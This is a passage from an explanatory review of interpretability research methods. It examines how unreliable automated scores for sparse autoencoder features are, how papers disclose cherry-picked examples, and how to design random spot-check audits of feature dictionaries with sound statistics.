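- the draw, with five random selections of ten texts from each feature's 100 strongest;
- the explainer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each explanation;
- the architecture, with three types of autoencoder.

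Gemini Flash was always the scorer. To measure consistency, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. An ICC of 0 means that two scores of one feature are no more alike than scores of two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, values of at least 0.75 are good and values under 0.5 are poor.

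These are the results, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

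Paraphrasing an explanation had little effect on its scores except in fuzzing, but replacing ten strong examples with ten others made the scores nearly unrelated. All the examples came from the top 100, so weak activations do not explain the disagreement.

In all five draws, the explainer described one Pythia feature as responding to algebraic equations, in almost the same words, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring. They also warn that checking whether explanations agree can't reveal this kind of instability.

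The ICC for simulation is low partly because the scores of all features shifted together between draws. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across draws. The version of the ICC used for draws counts such a shift as disagreement, even if every feature keeps its rank. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still very poor.

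The experiment may exaggerate how unreliable simulation is in general. The paper defines simulation as a prediction for each token, but with the prompt in its appendix, the model gives only one number per text. If the experiment used this prompt, each correlation used far fewer numbers than in ordinary simulation. A correlation computed from 20 numbers has a standard error of about 0.2, so it would vary a lot between draws even for a good explanation.

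For detection, the likely reason is the small test. With ten activating texts and ten random ones, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. Within each draw, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was between 0.05 and 0.06 on Pythia. Most features therefore differed by about one text out of 20, and differences that small can't be expected to reappear in another draw. Using more texts per feature would probably make the scores more consistent between draws.

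### High scores for incompatible explanations

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature can respond to different things in different kinds of text. In the Pythia results, the explainer described a feature for disease and infection as bacteria, diseases or viruses on three corpora, and as computer viruses on GitHub code. The feature's simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. "Infection, literal or figurative" might cover all four explanations, but a researcher who used only GitHub would have called it a computer virus feature.

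Other cases can't be reconciled so easily. One Apertus feature had four explanations:

| Corpus | Explanation, in brief | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Pile | Headings and introductory sections | 0.68 |
| C4 | Physical properties and processes | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Attribution of statements and beliefs | 0.82 |
| GitHub | Assembly language code | 0.82 |

These explanations have no obvious common theme, but each predicted the feature's activations fairly well on its own corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion in BERT, with annotators instead of a language model. Automated scoring didn't expose the illusion here, because each explanation was tested on the corpus it came from. Scoring the Wikipedia explanation on code, and the code explanation on Wikipedia, would be a more demanding test.

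Van der Ben and colleagues add that agreement was poor even between the Pile and C4. Both consist largely of general text, so specialization is a less convincing explanation for the poor agreement between them.

### Comparing types of autoencoder

Researchers often use automated scores to argue that a new type of autoencoder is better than an old one. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each of the five choices. In their detailed results for simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variation, the corpus for 38% and the architecture for 2%. Architecture accounted for at most 3% in every other case except detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% and the corpus for 46%.

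These percentages depend on which alternatives the researchers included. Replacing web pages with computer code is a drastic change, while all three autoencoders were reasonable designs, so architecture could still matter in other comparisons. But the results show that a difference in scores between two papers could easily come from the pipeline. For example, the same type of Apertus autoencoder, with the same explainer and corpus, averaged 0.62 on detection in one experiment and 0.70 in another, a gap about as large as the one between the best and worst architectures on that measure.

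The problem extends beyond written explanations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the quality metrics in SAEBench, the usual suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. It examines how much a metric changes when the same autoencoder is tested with a new random seed, how well the metric agrees with the truth on artificial data with known features, and whether it distinguishes autoencoders at different stages of training.

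Two metrics failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends against using them. Targeted Probe Perturbation tests whether removing a concept's features harms a classifier for that concept without affecting other classifiers. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether removing features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. The remaining metrics were noisier and worse at distinguishing autoencoders than researchers had assumed.

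The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing, which measures how well a few features can classify texts by concept. Even this metric was poor at separating variants of the same architecture. A paper that reports a small improvement from a modified autoencoder therefore needs repeated runs, whichever metric it uses.

### Picking showcase features by score

Choosing the features with the highest automated scores looks more objective than choosing them by eye. To test whether it identifies the same features each time, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws. They measured the overlap between two top tens, A and B, as

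J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

and divided it by the overlap expected from random choice. A result of 1 therefore means that the score does no better than picking features out of a hat.

| Score | Overlap relative to chance, Pythia | Overlap relative to chance, Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Detection | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Purity | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Fuzzing | 6.2 | 4.5 |

The researchers treat an overlap below 2 features as near chance, and the two values just above 2 are hardly better. The Pythia experiment had 239 features, so two random top-ten lists would share 0.4 features on average. Simulation, detection and purity each averaged an overlap of less than one feature in ten. Fuzzing averaged a little over two, although it was the least reliable score in other respects.

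A feature can reach the top ten because it is unusually clear or because the draw was lucky. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best 10 of 239 features average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected lead on a new draw is that lead multiplied by the reliability of the score. For detection on Pythia, the ICC is 0.18, so the lead would shrink to about 0.4 standard deviations. The features would still be slightly better than average, but by much less than a reader of the original scores would expect.

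If the paper's figures show examples from the same sample of texts used for scoring, they would still look convincing, because they contain the texts that the explanation fitted well. Authors can avoid this by choosing features with one sample and reporting scores and examples from another.

Averaging several draws also helps. If the errors in different draws are independent, the reliability of an average over m draws is

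r_m = m r / (1 + (m − 1) r)

where r is the reliability of one draw. Starting from 0.18, it would take about 14 draws to reach 0.75. Starting from the 0.07 for detection on Apertus, it would take about 40.

Selection by score can be reliable, as it was for Zimmermann and colleagues' image units, where each score was an average over 20 pairs of images and the scores covered a wide range. Anyone choosing features by score should therefore measure the score's reliability first.

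Unreliable scores for individual features can still give a useful average for a dictionary. If the errors are independent, the average of 100 scores has a typical error a tenth as large as that of a single score. But a shift that affects every feature, like the shift in simulation scores between draws of text, doesn't average out. This is a good reason to score both groups in any comparison with the same corpus, explainer and method of drawing texts.

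### The features with the largest share of activation

An average over randomly chosen features gives the same weight to one that fires on half of all tokens as to one that fires once in a million. Zhang and Wang argue that features should count for more if they account for more of the activation. They define the dominance of feature i on input x as its share of the total,

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

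and average this over all inputs. A feature that takes up 4% of the activation on half of all tokens has an average dominance of 2%. One that takes up 50% of the activation, but only on one token in 10,000, has an average dominance of 0.005%. Features for specific landmarks, scripts or people will usually be of the second kind, however strongly they fire.

Activation is concentrated in a few features. Zhang and Wang examined dictionaries of between 4,000 and 128,000 features. In the median autoencoder, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some autoencoders they supplied more than 30%.

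To test explanations across the activation range, the researchers divided the inputs for each feature into low, medium and high activation groups. Each question contained one text from each group. The scorer saw the explanation but not the activations, and had to rank the three texts by activation. Only a completely correct order counted, so random guessing would succeed one time in six.

This test can detect mistakes that yes-or-no scores miss. Zhang and Wang made artificial features and wrote false explanations that swapped the medium and high activations without changing when the feature fired. Their test ranked the correct explanation above the false one for all 80 features, while scores based only on whether the feature fired did so for at most 22.

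They then applied the test to more than 600 autoencoders and over 28,000 features. In each autoencoder, they compared the most dominant quarter of features with the rest. The dominant features averaged 61.8% and the others 64.1%.

This difference is statistically clear (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸) but small. It amounts to about 5% of the other features' advantage over guessing, and the dominant quarter did worse in only 65% of the autoencoders. It also varied by type:

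| Type of autoencoder | Dominant quarter | Difference from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 points |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 |

Zhang and Wang suggest that the last two types may be exceptions only because they allowed many features to be active at once.

The effect is probably real, although dominant features tend to fire often, and frequent features may be harder to describe in a sentence even if they have a single meaning. The gap persisted when the researchers compared features that fired about equally often, and when they asked for longer explanations. It also appeared in artificial data with known concepts, where no language model was involved. A feature for a grammatical pattern could still score badly just because the pattern is hard to put into words.

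The abstract describes dominant features as those "contributing most to model computation", which goes further than the measurement. Dominance is a share of activation, and an earlier example showed that a small activation can have a larger effect than a big one in a deep network. The result still weakens the defence that strong activations matter most, although that defence is about which activations of a single feature to look at. When features were compared with each other, those with the most activation were, if anything, slightly less interpretable than the ones an author could display instead.

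### Different examples, nearly the same effect

Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, meaning that the features add vectors with similar directions to the reconstruction. In the median autoencoder, features in the most dominant quarter were redundant with 1.64 times as many other features as the average active feature was.

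Redundant features can have quite different top-activating examples. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". In a test sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. A reader would label them differently, and both labels might be accurate.

But the two features' decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations at places where neither feature was active, both increased the score of "aim" as the next word by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61 on average). The overall changes in the model's output had a similarity of 0.94. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, because the autoencoder has divided one direction among several features that fire in different contexts.

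This is a single example, but similar pairs seem fairly common. In a broader analysis, 21.5% of redundant pairs fired in largely separate places. An explanation written from activating texts describes when each feature fires, and no score based on those texts can reveal that the two features in a pair have much the same effect. Counting well-explained features would also overestimate how many distinct directions the dictionary had found.

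### Scores based on the similarity of images

For image models, researchers can skip the written explanation and measure how much a unit's images resemble one another. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, use the Monosemanticity Score, which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025. For a given unit, it is

MS = Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢ aⱼ

where both sums run over all pairs of images, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, and aᵢ is the unit's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

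Multiplying the activations gives pairs of strongly activating images much more weight. Suppose 10 images activate a unit at 1 and 90 activate it at 0.1. The 10 strong images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2. Pairs of strong images make up less than 1% of all pairs but receive 26% of the weight. The score is 0.38, compared with 0.21 if every pair counted equally. Unlike a list of the top nine images, the score takes weak activations into account, but a minority of strong images can still raise it considerably.

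Jacquier and colleagues also measured class purity using ImageNet labels. For each unit, they found the class that activated it most often and calculated the share of its activating images that belonged to that class, first counting all activating images equally and then weighting them by activation. In one model, the average was 6.5% with equal counting and 22.4% with weighting. The units and images were the same, so weighting alone made the units look more than three times as pure.

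The 6.5% is misleading in the other direction. That autoencoder kept 128 of its 8,192 units active for each image, so a unit fired on 1.6% of images on average. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. A unit with the average rate would fire on about 780 of them, and even if these included all 50 from one class, its purity would be only 6.4%. A unit that fired on every dog and nothing else would also score badly, because ImageNet gives each breed its own class. Unweighted purity avoids favouring strong activations, but here it mostly reflects how often units fire.

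Looking at images from the whole range is more informative. Jacquier and colleagues displayed the ten strongest, ten middle and ten weakest activating images for a unit in an ordinary autoencoder that ranked 100th of 8,192 by Monosemanticity Score, roughly the top 1%. The images became less coherent as activation weakened. For the equally ranked unit in an autoencoder trained with an extra sparsity penalty, even the weakest activating images shared the theme of the strongest. A high score therefore did not guarantee that a unit's images were coherent across the whole range.

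The different scores favour strong activations to different degrees:

| Score | Inputs used | Does it favour strong activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with top-and-random sampling | Strongest and random texts | Yes, through the choice of texts |
| Detection in van der Ben and colleagues' study | Strongest and random texts | Yes, through the choice of texts |
| Detection with texts from the whole range | Activating and non-activating texts | Much less |
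| Zhang and Wang's ranking test | One text each with low, medium and high activation | No |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' image score | Images at both extremes | Yes, through the choice of images |
| Monosemanticity Score | All activating images | Yes, through the weights |
| Weighted class purity | All activating images | Yes, through the weights |
| Unweighted class purity | All activating images | No |

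Jacquier and colleagues measured similarity with the same image model whose activations the autoencoder had decomposed. Even an arbitrary direction could therefore get a fairly high Monosemanticity Score, by the same inequality that explained why random directions can produce coherent lists. Measuring similarity with an unrelated model would make the test more independent, and scoring random directions would show how much of a typical score comes from closeness alone.

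The Monosemanticity Score and both kinds of class purity also ignore images on which the unit is inactive, so they don't measure sensitivity.

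## How papers disclose selection, and how to run a spot-check audit

Ratings by people and by language models both depend on which features and texts authors select. Readers can allow for this only if authors report how they made the selection. If the dictionary is public, readers can also draw a fresh sample and check it themselves.

### What authors report about their choices

Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the features in their case studies for ease of testing. They chose features for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. This probably also favoured clean features, because a concept with its own alphabet is easy for a formula to recognize and presumably easy for an autoencoder to separate from others.

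Templeton and colleagues disclosed more in 2024. They warned that their four opening features were not representative, and alongside each feature's printed examples they linked to a larger random sample of its activations. Readers can use these links to correct for the choice of texts, but not for the choice of features.

The paper also explains how the researchers found features worth showing. Usually they wrote a prompt about a concept and looked at which features were most active. These often concerned punctuation or particular words, so the researchers also used sets of prompts, keeping features active on all of them and inactive on contrasting ones. For a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, they removed features also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, and the bridge feature then ranked first. To find a feature for insecure code, they trained a linear classifier on secure and vulnerable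 programs. These are sensible ways to search millions of features, but a feature found this way is bound to fit the prompts used to find it, so testing its label requires new prompts.

Templeton and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The features with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento, included ones for Bryant, the Lakers, Los Angeles and California. They call this "a somewhat cherry-picked example". Their method compares the right answer with a wrong one, and with some wrong answers it found features only broadly related to trivia or geography. On some other prompts, it found mainly features for the model's input or output, with no interesting steps in between. Disclosing these failures is useful, but the disclosure doesn't include how often they occur.

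Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a rough success rate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. These are diagrams of how features influence one another and the model's output on a single prompt. They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They describe their case studies as success cases, existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

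The one-quarter success rate is an informal estimate, and the researchers say it is difficult to quantify precisely. They also chose which prompts to try, so the rate on ordinary prompts could be quite different. Still, the estimate gives readers some idea of how many attempts failed for each published diagram.

In Lindsey and colleagues' best-known example, the model appears to choose a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line of a couplet, and suppressing them changed how the second line ended. They also report that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their dictionary may have lacked the right features.

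They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, which kept them from fitting the labels to those results. They did not preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison, and they acknowledge this when they say the method revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed.

Papers from 2026 disclose selection in more specific places. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of attribution graphs, compares human explanations with a language model's and states that it used the best of 20 descriptions from the model. When scores differ only by chance, the best of 20 averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so anyone who runs the pipeline once per group of features should expect worse descriptions.

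*ADAG* examines the circuit for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Lindsey and colleagues had already used as their introductory example. It notes that researchers had found similar steps in more than one model by interpreting the graphs manually. It then runs its automated pipeline on a dataset of questions about capitals. This is a good way to follow up a showcase example because it tests the explanation on cases that nobody picked for their clarity.

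### Public feature browsers

Feature browsers let readers see units that a paper doesn't show. OpenAI Microscope, launched in 2020, displayed visualizations and strongly activating photographs for the units of several image classifiers. Bricken and colleagues published a browser for every feature in 90 dictionaries, with examples from different activation levels and the next tokens that each feature makes more or less likely. A second view shows all the features active on each token of 25 texts. Readers can use it to check a feature's sensitivity by finding a passage about the concept the feature is named after and seeing whether the feature is active there.

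Neuronpedia, a public website for features of open models, also lets visitors enter their own text and produce attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used it to produce graphs for Gemma-2-2B with a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features. For each prompt, a language model wrote four or five variants with the same sentence structure but different content. If a supposed Texas feature is just as active when the prompt concerns another state, the label is wrong.

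If a browser covers a whole dictionary, a reader can pick 20 feature numbers at random and look them up in an afternoon. But the host still chooses the corpus and how many examples to display. Because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, outsiders can't test new text on its features and depend on the examples Anthropic publishes.

Readers also can't tell from a display whether someone chose a feature at random. A 2024 April Fools' Day post satirized this with a supposedly researcher-independent sample of features. One responded to events predicted by *The Simpsons*, and another's activations spelled out a message in Morse code. Because the post is satire, it isn't evidence about real features. But readers also have to rely on trust when a real paper merely calls its examples random.

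### A spot-check audit

A spot-check audit uses a random sample to estimate how clean a whole dictionary is. It can follow these steps:

1. Fix the population. Name the dictionary and the corpus, and decide which features to exclude as dead or too rare, before looking at any of them.
2. Draw the features at random with a published seed.
3. Write down what counts as a pass. For example, one label must fit at least 80% of a feature's activations.
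4. Sample each feature's activations from its whole range.
5. Add near misses, which are texts that fit the label, or almost fit it, but don't activate the feature.
6. Add random controls, such as random directions or features from an untrained network, displayed in the same way.
7. Hide from the raters which units are controls, and have two people rate at least some of the units independently.
8. Report every result, including the features that nobody could interpret.

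A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, so anyone who has it can repeat the draw. Researchers who publish the seed only afterwards could have tried several and kept the best sample. If 70% of features are clean and someone draws 100 features with each of 20 seeds, the best sample will contain about 79% clean features on average. Announcing the seed in advance or taking it from a future lottery draw prevents this.

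The activations in step 4 need weights if the auditor samples a fixed number from each part of the range. Let w be the share of all the feature's activations that fall in a band, and p the share of sampled activations in that band that fit the label. Then

specificity ≈ w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

For example, a feature might have these bands:

| Band | Share of activations | Share that fit the label |
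|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 20% |
| Medium | 9% | 70% |
| Strong | 1% | 100% |

Its estimated specificity is 0.18 + 0.063 + 0.01, or about 25%. A simple average of the last column would give 63%. The bands are still worth reporting separately, because someone who plans to use only strong activations will care most about the last row.

To find near misses, the auditor can write the label from one set of texts, then search a separate set for passages that fit it. Raters should judge whether each passage fits without knowing whether it activated the feature. If the passages that fit are a representative sample of the concept, the share of them that activated the feature estimates its sensitivity. Hand-picked near misses can show that a label is bad, but they can't be used to estimate sensitivity. A keyword search tends to find the most explicit mentions of the concept, which may be the easiest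 for the feature to detect.

Controls help to correct for generous raters. Solving the earlier approval formula for the share of clean features gives

π = (r − f) / (s − f)

Suppose raters approve 70% of the real features (r) and would approve 95% of clean ones (s). If they also approve 30% of the controls, which stand in for messy features (f), the estimated share of real features that are clean is 0.40/0.65, or about 62%. If they approve 60% of the controls, the estimate falls to 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. The correction assumes that raters approve messy features as often as they approve controls. It also counts every control as messy, although a feature from an untrained network may fire consistently on one word. Reporting the raw approval rates as well lets readers recompute the estimate under different assumptions.

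### Sampling features equally or by use

An auditor can sample features uniformly or favor the ones the model uses more. Uniform sampling estimates the share of features in the dictionary that are clean. To favor features by use, the auditor can pick a random token from the corpus and then pick one of the features active on it. This estimates how often someone examining the model as it runs will encounter a clean feature.

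Sampling features uniformly and sampling them by use can give very different answers. Suppose a dictionary has 900 rare features, each active on one token in 100,000, and 100 common features, each active on one token in 100. If 90% of the rare features and 40% of the common ones are clean, then 85% of the dictionary is clean. But the rare features account for less than 1% of the activity, so sampling by use gives about 40%. The gap between rare and common features is exaggerated in this example, since Zhang and Wang found only a small disadvantage for the features with the largest share of activation.

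A feature's activation is also an imperfect measure of how much the model uses it. In the Kobe Bryant example, Templeton and colleagues removed each active feature in turn and measured how much the answer changed. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The Lakers feature had the fifth-largest effect but ranked 70th by activation. An audit that tests explanations of the model's answers should therefore sample features by their effects.

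Templeton and colleagues found a way to estimate these effects with less compute, called attribution. It multiplies a feature's activation by the approximate effect of a small change along the feature's direction. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest measured effects. This result comes from a single cherry-picked prompt, but it suggests that sampling by attribution would suit such an audit better.

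### The denominator problem

About 65% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead, so an auditor would have to sample about 286 features to get 100 live ones. If 70 of those 100 were clean, the audit should report that result as both 70% of live features and about 25% of the dictionary. The first figure is more useful for studying active features, and the second for judging how much of a large dictionary was worth training.

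Whether a feature counts as "dead" also depends on how much text the auditor uses. A feature that fires on one token in 10 million has about a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, and a 97% chance in a sample of 320,000.

Van der Ben and colleagues used a corpus of that smaller size, 10,000 texts of 32 tokens each, and report how many features were left at each stage. They counted a feature as active if its activation exceeded a threshold at least once. These are the numbers for the Pile:

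| Stage | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Features drawn at random | 300 | 2,000 |
| Active at least once | 258 | 244 |
| At least ten activating texts | 143 | 130 |

Requiring ten activating texts would leave 48% of the features drawn for Pythia but only 6.5% of those drawn for Apertus. Many of the others might fire in a larger corpus, so they aren't necessarily dead or messy. A score based only on the last row would describe the features that fire most readily on the Pile. Every audit should include a table like this, with further rows for the features that raters judged and approved.

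Concepts missing from the dictionary don't appear in any of these counts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The dictionary was much more likely to have a feature for a concept that was common in text. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, or roughly one in 12 million for this dictionary. To measure coverage, an auditor has to start with a list of concepts and look for their features, rather than sample features from the dictionary.

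### How many features are enough

Suppose the auditor approves 70 of 100 random features. For an observed share p̂ in a sample of n, the Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 60% to 78%. Larger samples narrow it slowly:

| Features approved | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
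| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 280 of 400 | 65% to 74% |

A random sample of 100 features is about as informative for a dictionary of 12 million features as for one of 4,096, so having a very large dictionary is not a good reason to skip an audit.

A perfect result from a small sample is weaker than it looks. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n features is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

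q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 features with no failures, the bound is about 14%. It drops below 5% at 59 features without a failure, and below 1% at 299. This calculation applies only to random samples, not to showcase features.

Comparing two dictionaries takes a larger sample than estimating the quality of one. If 60% of the features in one dictionary are clean and 70% in the other, an auditor needs about 350 features from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 from each, the auditor would often be unable to distinguish it from chance.

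Looking at more activations of the same features is a poor substitute for looking at more features. If an auditor judges m activations per feature, and judgements about one feature have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size for the dictionary's average specificity is

total activations / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If an auditor judges ten activations from each of 100 features and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 judgements are equivalent to only about 180 independent ones. Judging two activations from each of 500 features would be equivalent to about 670. But the auditor still needs to judge enough activations per feature to decide whether that feature passes.

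None of these intervals account for raters' mistakes. If raters approve too many messy features, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be too high.

### Checking and reporting automated scores

An audit can use a language model instead of human raters, but it should then test whether the scores are stable. Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring with one part of the procedure changed. They recommend changing the random selection of texts first, because this takes few resources and often affects the scores most. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the highest-scoring features in different runs overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. None of their four scores reached the correlation threshold when they drew new random texts.

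The second threshold is very lenient. Top-ten lists can pass even if they share fewer than one feature on average, as they did for detection on Pythia. That overlap may be enough to show that selection isn't pure chance, but it's far too small to justify presenting the top ten as the dictionary's clearest features. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the check as a minimum condition that doesn't guarantee validity.

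They also provide a checklist of what papers should report:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them |
| Draws | Number of independent selections of examples |
| Explainer | Name and version of the model that wrote the explanations |
| Stability | At least one measure of how consistent the scores are |

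The list is short enough that authors might use it, but it covers the choice of examples better than the choice of features. Authors could complete every row after scoring only their favourite features, so the list should also cover how they sampled features and how many they excluded. Authors should also name the scorer as well as the explainer, and describe the texts that don't activate the feature, since easy negatives can make a vague explanation look accurate.

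### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Researchers often want features related to something in particular, such as insecure code or positive sentiment, rather than a random sample. Searching for them raises the same multiple-testing problem as the dead salmon study. Among 32,000 unrelated features, about 1,600 will appear related by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, a statistical method that aims to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. The researcher generates an artificial partner for each feature. These partners have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do. Because the researcher makes them without using the sentiment labels, they provide no extra information about sentiment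 once the original features are known.

A classifier then predicts sentiment from the real features and the knockoffs together. For feature j, the method compares the sizes of their weights:

Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with very negative values therefore estimates how many very positive values are due to chance. The method selects every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

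(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar set q at 0.1 and used 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He tested 512 of the 32,768 features in a dictionary for the small language model Pythia-70M, choosing those with the highest average activation. The method selected 129 of the 512, about 25%, with a threshold of 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features had values of −0.158 or lower.

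The experiment tested whether features help to predict sentiment, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the remaining 75% of the tested features "represent noise or spurious correlations". A clean feature for dates or Korean text might not help to predict sentiment, and a feature that does track sentiment could fail the test because another feature carries the same information. Selection also doesn't show that a feature is interpretable. The highest-ranked feature fired on 74% of the sentences, which would be unusual for a narrow concept.

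The guarantee is only approximate here. It requires that swapping a feature with its knockoff leave their joint distribution unchanged. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but activations in an ordinary sparse autoencoder are never negative and are often exactly zero, so real and knockoff activations are easy to tell apart. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but claims in the introduction that the method does not assume normality. Enkhbayar also presents the selected features' much higher W values as evidence that they are genuine, but the method selected them for having high W values. Repeating the selection on new sentences would give better evidence, as would adding artificial features known to be irrelevant and counting how many the method selects.
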